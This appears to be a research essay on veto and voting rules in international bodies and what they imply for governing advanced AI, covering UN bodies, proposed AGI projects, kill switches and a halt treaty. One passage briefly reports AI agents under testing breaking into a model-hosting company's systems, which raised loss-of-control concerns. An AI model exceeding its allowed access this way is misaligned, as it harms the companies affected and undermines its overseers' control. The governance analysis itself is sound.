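Reputational pressure seems to work best on governments that care what their critics think and have little to lose by giving way. France co-sponsored the 2022 resolution shortly before its adoption, after the other 26 EU members had. Many states have condemned Russia's vetoes on Syria and the United States' vetoes on Gaza, but both governments have generally judged their ally or their own war more important than the criticism.

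The EU may find it easiest to limit the votes of states that have not yet joined. The Commission wants future accession treaties to include a 15-year safeguard that would let the EU suspend a new member's vote in the Council if it seriously backslid on the rule of law or democracy (The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026)). Existing members would lose nothing by agreeing to this, and a candidate might accept it in order to join. The safeguard would not stop Hungary, or a new member in good standing, from using its veto.

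## Voting rules in proposals for international AI bodies

Limiting a veto is easier before anyone holds it. Governments can still do this for advanced AI because they have not yet created a worldwide body with binding powers over it. Researchers have drafted voting rules for several such bodies, and the drafts differ widely in who could block which decisions.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI by consensus in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all states. Neither body can order a government or a company to do anything.

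The UN's AI panel publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs, and no government has to approve them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) describes how developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. Governments do approve the summaries of each report by the UN's climate panel, and this has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

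The AI panel's independence lets it publish quickly on awkward subjects. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its first brief, published on 21 September, was about AI agents that OpenAI was testing and that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. At the UN, the Security Council is responsible for collective security, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each have a veto there.

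Nearly 170 states took part in the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found little common ground in their statements. For example, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Wider access to AI was the most promising shared aim.

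The meeting mainly produced an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. States did not have to vote on it. At the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the new co-chairs will be expected to work towards common understandings, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). That will be harder because, although including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, it tends to limit agreement to what the most reluctant countries will accept.

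### Votes in an Intelsat-style project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a much more powerful body, in which a group of mainly democratic countries would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. He prefers this to a UN-led project partly because a UN project could stall in the Security Council. He presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

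The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would vote according to how much of the project they own. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", which mainly means not training the most powerful models without permission. The project would sell the last 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

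Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would have to agree. Major decisions include what values and limits to train into the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The table shows how some possible votes would turn out if the eight smaller founders had equal shares and countries bought all the equity on sale.

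| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders and nobody else | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Eight founders, including the United States, and nobody else | 65.1% | 8 | Passes | Fails |
| The United States, four other founders and all other countries | 92.5% | 5 | Passes | Fails |

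The United States could pass or block ordinary decisions alone. It could also block major decisions alone, as could any four founders together. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, for example, could block a major decision with only about 7.5% of the votes between them.

Countries outside the founding group would have at most 33% of the vote, just short of the third they would need to block a major decision. MacAskill wants China to join as an ordinary member, but even if it bought all the equity on sale, it could not block anything alone. The nine founders' 67% is barely enough to pass a major decision, so if one dissented, the rest would need outside votes.

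These shares are uncertain because MacAskill does not specify whether equity without a vote counts towards the total. If it does not, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5%. It would have two-thirds of the votes by itself until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 points on sale, and it would keep that majority if companies bought nearly all of them.

The main text would still require six founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, the United States might at first be able to decide everything alone, and its eight allies among the founders could not block a major decision without outside help.

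The appendix also has a longer list of major decisions, which includes changing and enforcing the treaty. The United States could therefore veto enforcement against itself, the kind of veto that Baruch tried to abolish in 1946. Unlike a veto on deployment, which keeps a new model out of use, this veto would leave a violation unpunished.

Starting or pausing a training run is on neither list, so these seem to be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone within a safety policy that had passed with two-thirds of the votes. Members would also need the project's permission to train their own models using more than 10²⁷ calculations. Granting permission is not on either list, so the United States could presumably grant it to an American company over everyone else's objections.

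### Who could switch the project off

Voting rights would give other countries little control if the United States built AGI on its own territory and then seized the data centres. To guard against this, MacAskill would put half the computing power in other founding countries and give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches. He does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone, whether a switch would stop every data centre or only some, or who could restart them.

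If each leader could stop everything alone, each founder would have a veto over the whole project, including decisions on which it had been outvoted. Strictly, this right to shut the project down would be an initiative right rather than a veto. If each of the nine founders independently had a 5% chance of wanting a shutdown in a given year, the chance that at least one would want it is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A founder could also threaten a shutdown to get something unrelated, as Hungary used its vetoes over Ukraine to get EU money released.

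The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a shutdown switch shared by several countries. Each would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signals to the data centres, which would keep running as long as enough signals arrived. If the data centres needed signals from four of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal, six would have to withhold theirs to force a shutdown. No country could then stop the project alone, but six would have to act together to shut it down if the United States tried to take it over.

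Under MacAskill's proposal, the project would encrypt the model weights, if the technology allows, and divide them among the nine founding countries. Decryption would require six of the nine to agree, so any four could block it. This would give the allies a veto that the United States could not override just by ignoring a vote. But MacAskill does not discuss how often the founders would have to agree. If the project had to decrypt the weights only once, before first running a model, the allies could not block its use afterwards.

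### The original Intelsat

The plan takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes Intelsat's voting rules in detail. Each member's share of the vote was based on its estimated use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5% however many countries joined.

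Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. On a few of these subjects, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply all the extra votes. European governments that voted together could delay a budget, contract or launch for 60 days, but they could block decisions on the remaining important subjects permanently.

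The two voting thresholds are almost equally demanding for the United States. In 1964 it needed 12.5 of the other members' 39.9 points, and under MacAskill's plan it would need about 14.7 of their 48, or roughly 31% in each case. MacAskill's plan adds a separate requirement for six founders and has no 60-day rule, so a dispute could last indefinitely.

In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The United States may have taken its allies' views seriously, or the allies may have seen little point in opposing a member with a majority of the votes. The vote totals do not show which explanation is right, just as they do not show pocket vetoes in the Security Council.

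American negotiators kept Intelsat out of the UN partly because they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would delay the talks. To get a quick deal on its own terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40%.

MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States gave up control of Intelsat when its lead in satellites was expected to shrink. If AGI made the United States much stronger than its partners, it would have less reason to give up control again. Before AGI, the partners would have some influence that does not depend on votes. For example, the Netherlands makes equipment that the most advanced chip factories need, and could threaten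 to withhold it.

### An atomic agency for AI

An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect AI projects run by others rather than run its own. The IAEA's board takes most decisions by simple majority and without vetoes, so Russia and China could not block its 2025 finding against Iran.

The board has much less power to penalize violations. The agency can withdraw its technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but its statute leaves stronger measures to the Security Council. If an AI agency worked the same way, its board could find that an American or Chinese company had trained a forbidden model, and the United States or China could then veto any penalty in the Security Council. Other governments could still cite the finding when imposing their own sanctions.

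Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, treat the IAEA's right to inspect as a form of veto. This overstates the agency's power. Inspectors can refuse to vouch for a country, but they cannot stop its nuclear programme or force their way in, as Iran has shown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the agency helps to verify, also lets the five permanent members of the Security Council keep their nuclear weapons. An AI agency with a similar exemption for the leading powers would miss most of the development it was supposed to monitor.

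Bostrom doubts that such an agency could be ready in time. Judging by the history of international organisations, he thinks it could take years or decades to develop and would probably still struggle with enforcement and technical competence.

### Bostrom's open investment model

Bostrom would avoid the delay by leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments anywhere could buy. Each company would be subject to the laws of its home country, which he assumes for most of his discussion is the United States. He thinks present arrangements are already fairly close to this, since several leading AI developers and their suppliers sell shares to the public.

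Foreign governments could vote as shareholders, but their influence would depend on the class of shares they held. Bostrom's example has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares were in the third class and the rest in the first, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. He suggests no country should own more than perhaps 20% of the company, but a limit on ownership would not by itself limit votes. He describes the numbers as illustrations and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread.

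The host government would have the strongest veto. It could forbid the company to develop or deploy a model, and no number of foreign shareholders could overrule it. Other governments could ban a product only in their own countries, though any that hosted a data centre could seize the centre as a last resort. If the host broke its promises to investors, enough of these other governments could use shared keys like those described above to halt the data centres.

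Bostrom argues that the company and the government would hold a kind of "dual veto", because the company can also refuse to make something that the government would allow. This check is much stronger when there is only one company. Bostrom acknowledges that if there are several, one that refuses may lose the business to a competitor. Each company can then go ahead without the others' agreement, so adding companies makes it more likely that one of them will.

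### A treaty to halt superintelligence

All the designs described so far would allow someone to build AGI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments stop AI development well before it produces AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks such AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, fewer than some companies had already used by 2025, and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

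Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council, which would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to new decisions, and either could veto any decision of the treaty's technical body. The council could admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can respond quickly. If each member independently approved 95% of proposals, a two-member council would pass about 90% of them, and every added member would lower that figure.

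Training runs would be refused by default. No run in the middle range could start anywhere in the world unless inspectors from both countries were at the site and approved it. The general ban would also stay in place unless both governments agreed to relax it.

Elsewhere in the draft, disagreement would weaken the halt:

- **Inspections:** A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of both council members, so either could block one on its own territory.
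- **Violations:** Both would apparently have to agree that someone had broken the treaty, including when one of them was the accused.
- **Orders to pause:** The technical body could stop a run that showed worrying behaviour, but the veto over its decisions seems to cover this order too.
- **Emergency changes:** The technical body's head could tighten the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both members approved it.
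- **Appointments:** Both would have to agree on who that head should be, and Russia and China have already used a similar rule to keep the UN's Iran sanctions panel empty.

The emergency rule matters because a fixed limit on computing becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, after two years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would once have needed nine times as much computing. The treaty would restrict the research behind this trend, but if some of it continued in secret, a member that refused to lower the limit would be allowing more capable AI to be built.

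The draft makes up for some of these vetoes by letting governments act alone. The United States and China would each check compliance with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Any country in the treaty could also take "protective actions" against a project if it had credible evidence that the project was aimed at superintelligence. These actions range from computer sabotage to military strikes and need no prior vote. The draft bases them on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Baruch's delegation also wanted to stretch in 1946.

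The Executive Council would review each such action afterwards. But if both members had to agree to condemn an action, each could block condemnation of its own strike. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, but countries outside the treaty would not have made that promise. The more governments that can carry out a strike, the more likely one is to act on mistaken evidence. Scher and colleagues argue that, whatever a treaty allowed, governments would use force against a project they thought could kill everyone, and that written conditions would make misuse less likely. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

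### Vetoes inside research institutions

Sahoo and colleagues would give a veto to new university committees rather than to governments. The committees could stop the transfer or deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or a breach of international law, but they would not control what researchers study or publish. They would include people from the communities most exposed to the harm, with the same voting power as technical experts. The proposal also includes a right of appeal, and protection for anyone who refuses to take part in military work.

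The argument starts from the observation that responsibility for military AI is spread among researchers, funders, universities and companies, each of which can blame the others. In a simple model of this, *n* organisations form a chain, and each has a probability *α* of coordinating with the next. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is *αⁿ⁻¹*/*n*, which is 13% for six organisations and *α* = 0.95. In a second part of the model, competing institutions choose how much restraint to show on a scale from 0 to 1. With the default values, they all settle on 0.15, because the lost funding and other burdens from showing more restraint would outweigh the gain in reputation.

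The model is less informative about whether a veto would work as a remedy, because it assumes that it does. It sets enforceable responsibility to 100% wherever a veto exists, and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces.

A committee's veto also covers only its own institution. If one university refuses to hand a system to an army, another can supply something similar and collect the funding. To address this, the proposal calls for funders, conferences and the websites that host research to impose the same conditions on everyone. But an army can also develop AI in its own laboratories or buy it from a company, and university committees have no vote in either case.

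## How far the veto records carry over to AI

No worldwide body yet has binding powers over advanced AI, so forecasts about vetoes in one have to rest on how states have used vetoes over wars, sanctions and taxes. Six patterns recur often enough to serve as predictions, though each could prove wrong.

### Six predictions

Veto holders will shield themselves and their allies. Russia has done so over Ukraine and Syria, and the United States over Israel. Britain, France and the United States, which all had strong economic ties with South Africa, jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981, according to Security Council Report. But all three accepted an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. If the United States and China held vetoes in an AI body, they would tend to block penalties against their own developers and those of close partners, while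 letting through similar penalties against others. It would be strong evidence against this prediction if the body adopted a serious penalty against a veto holder's own developer when the holder could have blocked it.

When a veto blocks an AI body from acting, its members will still be able to act alone. Russia's veto power did not keep NATO out of the Kosovo war, and Hungary's did not keep other EU governments from arming Ukraine. If an AI body refused to approve an American or Chinese training run, the run would probably go ahead anyway, unless the body controlled something the run needed, such as chips or decryption keys. This prediction would be wrong if a leading AI state repeatedly gave up runs it wanted because it had lost a vote.

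If inspectors' authority expires every year, members that dislike inspections will demand concessions at each renewal. Russia used renewals to cut the UN's aid crossings into Syria from four to one, then ended the arrangement. An AI inspectorate on annual terms would therefore probably lose sites or powers over successive renewals, and would keep them longer if its authority had no end date.

A single government that cares less than the others about a decision can trade its consent for concessions, often on something unrelated. How much it gets depends on how easily the others can act without it. Hungary probably got EU money released for letting Ukraine's accession talks open, but got very little for approving aid that the other 26 governments could have provided on their own. In an AI body, the largest concessions are likely to go to members that the rest cannot replace or work around.

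When a veto blocks a majority, its members will take their work to bodies without a veto, which will usually have weaker powers. After Russia used its veto to end the UN panel on North Korea, eleven governments set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* argues that precedents give the General Assembly three ways to respond to the veto that ended the Western Sahara mission after 35 years. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis, the Assembly sent the first armed UN peacekeeping force to Egypt, but needed Egypt's consent to do so. For AI, deadlock will probably lead to reports, registers and voluntary testing, and rarely to binding limits on training.

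Finally, an AI body's first voting rule will probably last unless its founders give it an end date. UN members have never amended the Charter to limit the veto, and EU governments have never used their current passerelle clauses to give up unanimity. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, is a partial exception. The United States accepted a smaller share of the votes there in 1973, but it had promised at the start to renegotiate.

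### Voting rules in other organisations

The Security Council and the EU are only two organisations, and both are unusual. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, cites data by Blake and Payton on 266 organisations. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% votes weighted by size or contribution. Small organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. An AI body with a security role would therefore probably start with vetoes of some kind.

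The same overview describes a survey in which staff of international organisations rated problem-solving lower where members decided by consensus. This fits the view that vetoes cause deadlock, but governments may insist on consensus where the problems are hardest. In that case the organisations would struggle under any voting rule.

Comparing each organisation with its own past removes part of this difficulty. Among 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011, those that moved towards majority voting tended to make more decisions over the long run. The pattern holds without the UN and the EU. It is somewhat fragile, because it loses statistical significance without an adjustment for events that affected every organisation in the same year. The comparison also measures the number of decisions, not what they achieved, so an organisation that adopts a dozen trivial resolutions looks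 more productive than one that agrees on a single strict treaty.

In those 30 organisations, giving independent officials more authority was associated with fewer decisions on average. *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs' Ability to Deal with Challenges* (Sommerer, Verhaegen and Dijkstra, 2026) surveyed 763 experts, who compared pairs of fictional organisations and judged how well each would survive and carry out its mandate. For organisations facing gridlock, however, the experts thought independent initiatives by the leadership would help most. The two results measure different things, and opinions about fictional organisations are weaker evidence than records of real ones. Both are still relevant to some AI proposals that give officials independent authority, such as the technical head who could tighten training limits for 30 days without waiting for member states.

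Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, questions how much formal rules matter. He argues that organisations perform badly mainly because states tend to use them for narrow national interests, and that misbehaviour by officials is a lesser problem. Performance improves when officials are independent in practice, but formal independence is not enough. If Lall is right, abolishing a veto would leave the interests behind it in place. A state that lost a vote on AI could still withhold money, turn away inspectors or ignore the result.

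### One dangerous training run under two defaults

A veto over AI could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on what happens when members disagree. Suppose five states must judge a proposed training run that is dangerous, and each independently has a 50% chance of recognising the danger.

If the run needs permission from all five states, it goes ahead only if all five wrongly approve it. The probability of that is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the states stop the run 97% of the time. If the run instead goes ahead unless all five agree to halt it, all five must recognise the danger. The probability of that is also 1 in 32, so they halt the run only 3% of the time. The two cases differ only in the default outcome, since the states, their judgement and their vetoes are the same.

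This does not make the first rule better in general, because states that decided by coin toss would also refuse 97% of safe runs. The next table adds a majority rule and a case where each state judges both kinds of run correctly 90% of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped (50% accuracy) | Safe runs stopped (50% accuracy) | Dangerous runs stopped (90% accuracy) | Safe runs stopped (90% accuracy) |
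|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must permit a run | 97% | 97% | Over 99.99% | 41% |
| Three of the five decide | 50% | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| All five must agree to a halt | 3% | 3% | 59% | Under 0.01% |

When states judge accurately, a majority vote rarely approves a dangerous run or blocks a safe one. Requiring unanimity catches slightly more dangerous runs but blocks many more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous run is far worse than blocking a safe one. If one run in a hundred is dangerous and the states are 90% accurate, a dangerous run would have to do about 4,600 times as much harm as blocking a safe one to justify unanimity. Someone who thinks a dangerous run could kill everyone would easily accept that ratio, but someone who expects an expensive accident might not.

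Real states would not judge independently. They might all rely on the developer's own safety tests, and if those tests missed the danger, five vetoes would protect no better than one. If each state is right half the time and all five share one judgement, both rules stop half of dangerous runs. If the states share a judgement half the time and judge separately otherwise, the permission rule stops 73% of dangerous runs and the halt rule stops 27%. Adding veto holders therefore makes a permission rule safer only if they have their own evidence.

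They would also have different interests. Suppose one of the five hosts the run and always supports it. The other four would still stop the run 94% of the time if it needed everyone's permission, but they could never stop it if a halt needed everyone's consent, because the host would refuse.

Side payments make the results of the two rules more similar. If a sponsor can afford to buy off two objectors, its run is stopped only when at least three states object, so the permission rule stops 50% of dangerous runs instead of 97%. Supporters of a halt could likewise raise the share they stop from 3% to 50% by buying off two holdouts. But the sponsor will probably find the money more easily, because it keeps the profit from the run, whereas a halt benefits everyone and each supporter would like the others to pay. Payments also give a state a reason to object to a run it does not mind.

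### Resolution 1540

The permanent members sometimes agree on binding rules for the whole world. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In a British statement to the Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, MacNaughtan calls it the only universal, legally binding instrument with that purpose.

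The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* gives every state three main duties. States must not help non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it illegal for these groups to acquire, make or use such weapons, or to try. They must also control the weapons and related materials through secure storage, border checks and export licences.

The permanent members took about six months to agree on Resolution 1540. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces the text from the first draft, which the five began to discuss in October 2003, a month after President George W. Bush had asked for a resolution. Early versions called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments if necessary, a word critics linked to an American-led campaign to stop such cargoes at sea and elsewhere. China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the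 word was removed. The UN Security Council's record of the vote (2004) lists the other four permanent members among the sponsors.

The rest of the Council did not formally receive the draft until March 2004. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) describes an open meeting that April where more than 30 states from outside the Council also commented. India objected that fifteen states were making law for everyone, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". Pakistan feared that some governments would treat the resolution as permission to use force. Britain answered that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Several speakers would have preferred a treaty negotiated by all UN members, but recognised that this could take years.

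The five permanent members gave up very little. The resolution leaves all rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty untouched, and that treaty lets them keep their nuclear weapons. The early drafts did not mention disarmament. Other states pressed for a reference to it, but the final text mentions it only in the preamble, which imposes no duties. Datan thinks the American and British drafters probably expected this demand and held the reference back as a bargaining tactic.

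Twenty years later, by contrast, Russia vetoed a resolution against putting nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The United States and Japan proposed it in April 2024, when Washington was accusing Russia of developing such a weapon. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the draft should have covered all weapons in space.

These votes, like the Council's record on sanctions, suggest that veto holders restrain others more readily than themselves. During the Cold War the Council imposed sanctions only on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, and it has never imposed any on a permanent member. The five have accepted limits on themselves mainly through treaties, such as the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons, which all of them have joined. Unlike a Council resolution aimed at one of the five, a treaty lets a state refuse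 to join and gives it promises from its rivals if it does.

By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a first report under Resolution 1540, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. But the committee that oversees the resolution failed for months that year to agree on a programme of work. It includes all fifteen Council members, and any one of them can block its experts' proposals by objecting. The United States blamed China for the delay, which China denied, and accused Russia of keeping the experts away from events on subjects such as synthetic pathogens. Russia answered that the committee must stay within its mandate and leave out subjects such as digital development.

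By March 2026 the committee had adopted a new programme but had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The Russian Mission to the UN still describes the resolution as a global platform for cooperation. Even where all five permanent members support a rule, they may disagree about how closely to monitor it. The duties have no end date, so these disputes have not put them at risk.

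An AI resolution similar to Resolution 1540 seems feasible for dangers from groups that no permanent member protects, such as criminals who steal a powerful model or use one to develop a pathogen. A resolution that limited the leading AI companies would be harder to write. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this includes an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without authorisation. If an AI resolution copied this definition, a government could exempt its own developers by licensing them. The duty to secure dangerous materials is broader, though, and an AI version of it could require every state to protect the weights of powerful models from theft.

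Judging by the UN record, the permanent members are likely to agree on rules against misuse by outsiders well before they agree to limit training in their own countries. The record would prove a poor guide if the United States and China accepted limits on their own largest training runs, checked by inspectors, before agreeing on rules for outsiders.

### Where AI may differ

Far fewer states matter in AI than in EU taxation. The United States and China lead, and an agreement between them might be enough to begin with. With only two governments involved, there would be fewer chances of a refusal, but neither could be replaced. If either refused a limit on training, the other would have to restrain itself alone or go without a limit.

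Another difference is that private companies train most of the leading models. Even in the international project that MacAskill designed for Forethought, governments would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Private development could make agreement easier, because governments routinely regulate companies and might mind limits on companies less than limits on their own armies. But a government that expects its companies to bring it wealth or military power has reason to protect them. Ireland, for example, which hosts several American technology companies, helped block the EU's digital tax.

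AI may also develop too quickly for this kind of diplomacy. Six months was fast for a resolution that binds every state, and EU tax directives have taken more than a decade. MacAskill considers a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of 100,000 in one year. At a steady rate, it would fall about 300-fold during six months of talks, and a limit based on the computing power used in training would be out of date before it took effect. Faster progress makes the default outcome matter more, because more of the important period passes without a decision.

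Checking compliance could be harder than it is for nuclear weapons. A large data centre is difficult to hide because it needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but the same machines can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers. Atomic negotiators faced the same ambiguity in 1946. Anyone who steals a model's weights can also copy them like any other file. If inspectors cannot establish what happened, a government can cite the doubt to justify vetoing a penalty, and nobody can show that it is merely protecting its own company.

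If the predictions fail, the most likely reason is that advanced AI could endanger the veto holders themselves. Russia and the United States could wait while wars continued in Syria and Gaza because the people dying were from other countries. If a developer lost control of a very capable AI system, Americans and Chinese would be in danger along with everyone else. A veto holder can change its position when blocking agreement would lead to a bad enough outcome, as Russia did in 2013 when it accepted the removal of Syria's chemical weapons because the alternative was an American attack on its ally.

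MacAskill also warns against assuming that governments would behave as they do now if they believed that another country building AGI first would strip them of all power. But this is mainly fear of a rival, and it could lead a government to speed up its own work and refuse any limit. Fear of the technology itself would do more to encourage agreement, though governments would have to feel it in time. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to expect a sudden acceleration. In 1946 Washington and Moscow both understood what atomic bombs could do, and they still could not agree on how to control them.

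### Limits of the evidence

The count of vetoes leaves out pocket vetoes, which are threats to veto a draft. Security Council Report suggests that a think tank or university could document these threats systematically, recording who made each one, how, and what the draft would have said. The researchers would sometimes have to choose between conflicting accounts, because one diplomat may report a threat that another denies making. The record would show more obstruction than the count of vetoes does, but it might also show threats that led to a better text.

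People who study the veto also tend to choose crises in which the Council failed, and a study limited to Syria, Ukraine and Gaza would make the Council look less successful than it is. By the end of 2025, the Council had adopted more than 2,800 resolutions, and vetoes had stopped 264 proposals, fewer than one for every ten resolutions adopted. That ratio overstates the Council's success, however, because sponsors often drop drafts they expect to fail and many resolutions only renew existing mandates.

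The cases are not independent either. Every veto of a draft on Syria or Ukraine came from Russia, sometimes joined by China, and Viktor Orbán was behind most of the EU's blocks over the war in Ukraine. Some of the apparent effect of the voting rules may therefore be due to the Russian and Hungarian governments. The six predictions also come from the same cases that seem to confirm them, so only new cases can properly test them.

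No one can observe the same organisation with and without its veto, but the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, offers a rough comparison. Forethought's overview suggests that the Authority lost the United States as a member because it would not weight votes by size or contribution, although American senators have also had other objections to the treaty behind it. If great powers stay out of any body that could outvote them, an AI institution without a veto may reach decisions easily but have no authority over the countries where companies train the most dangerous models.
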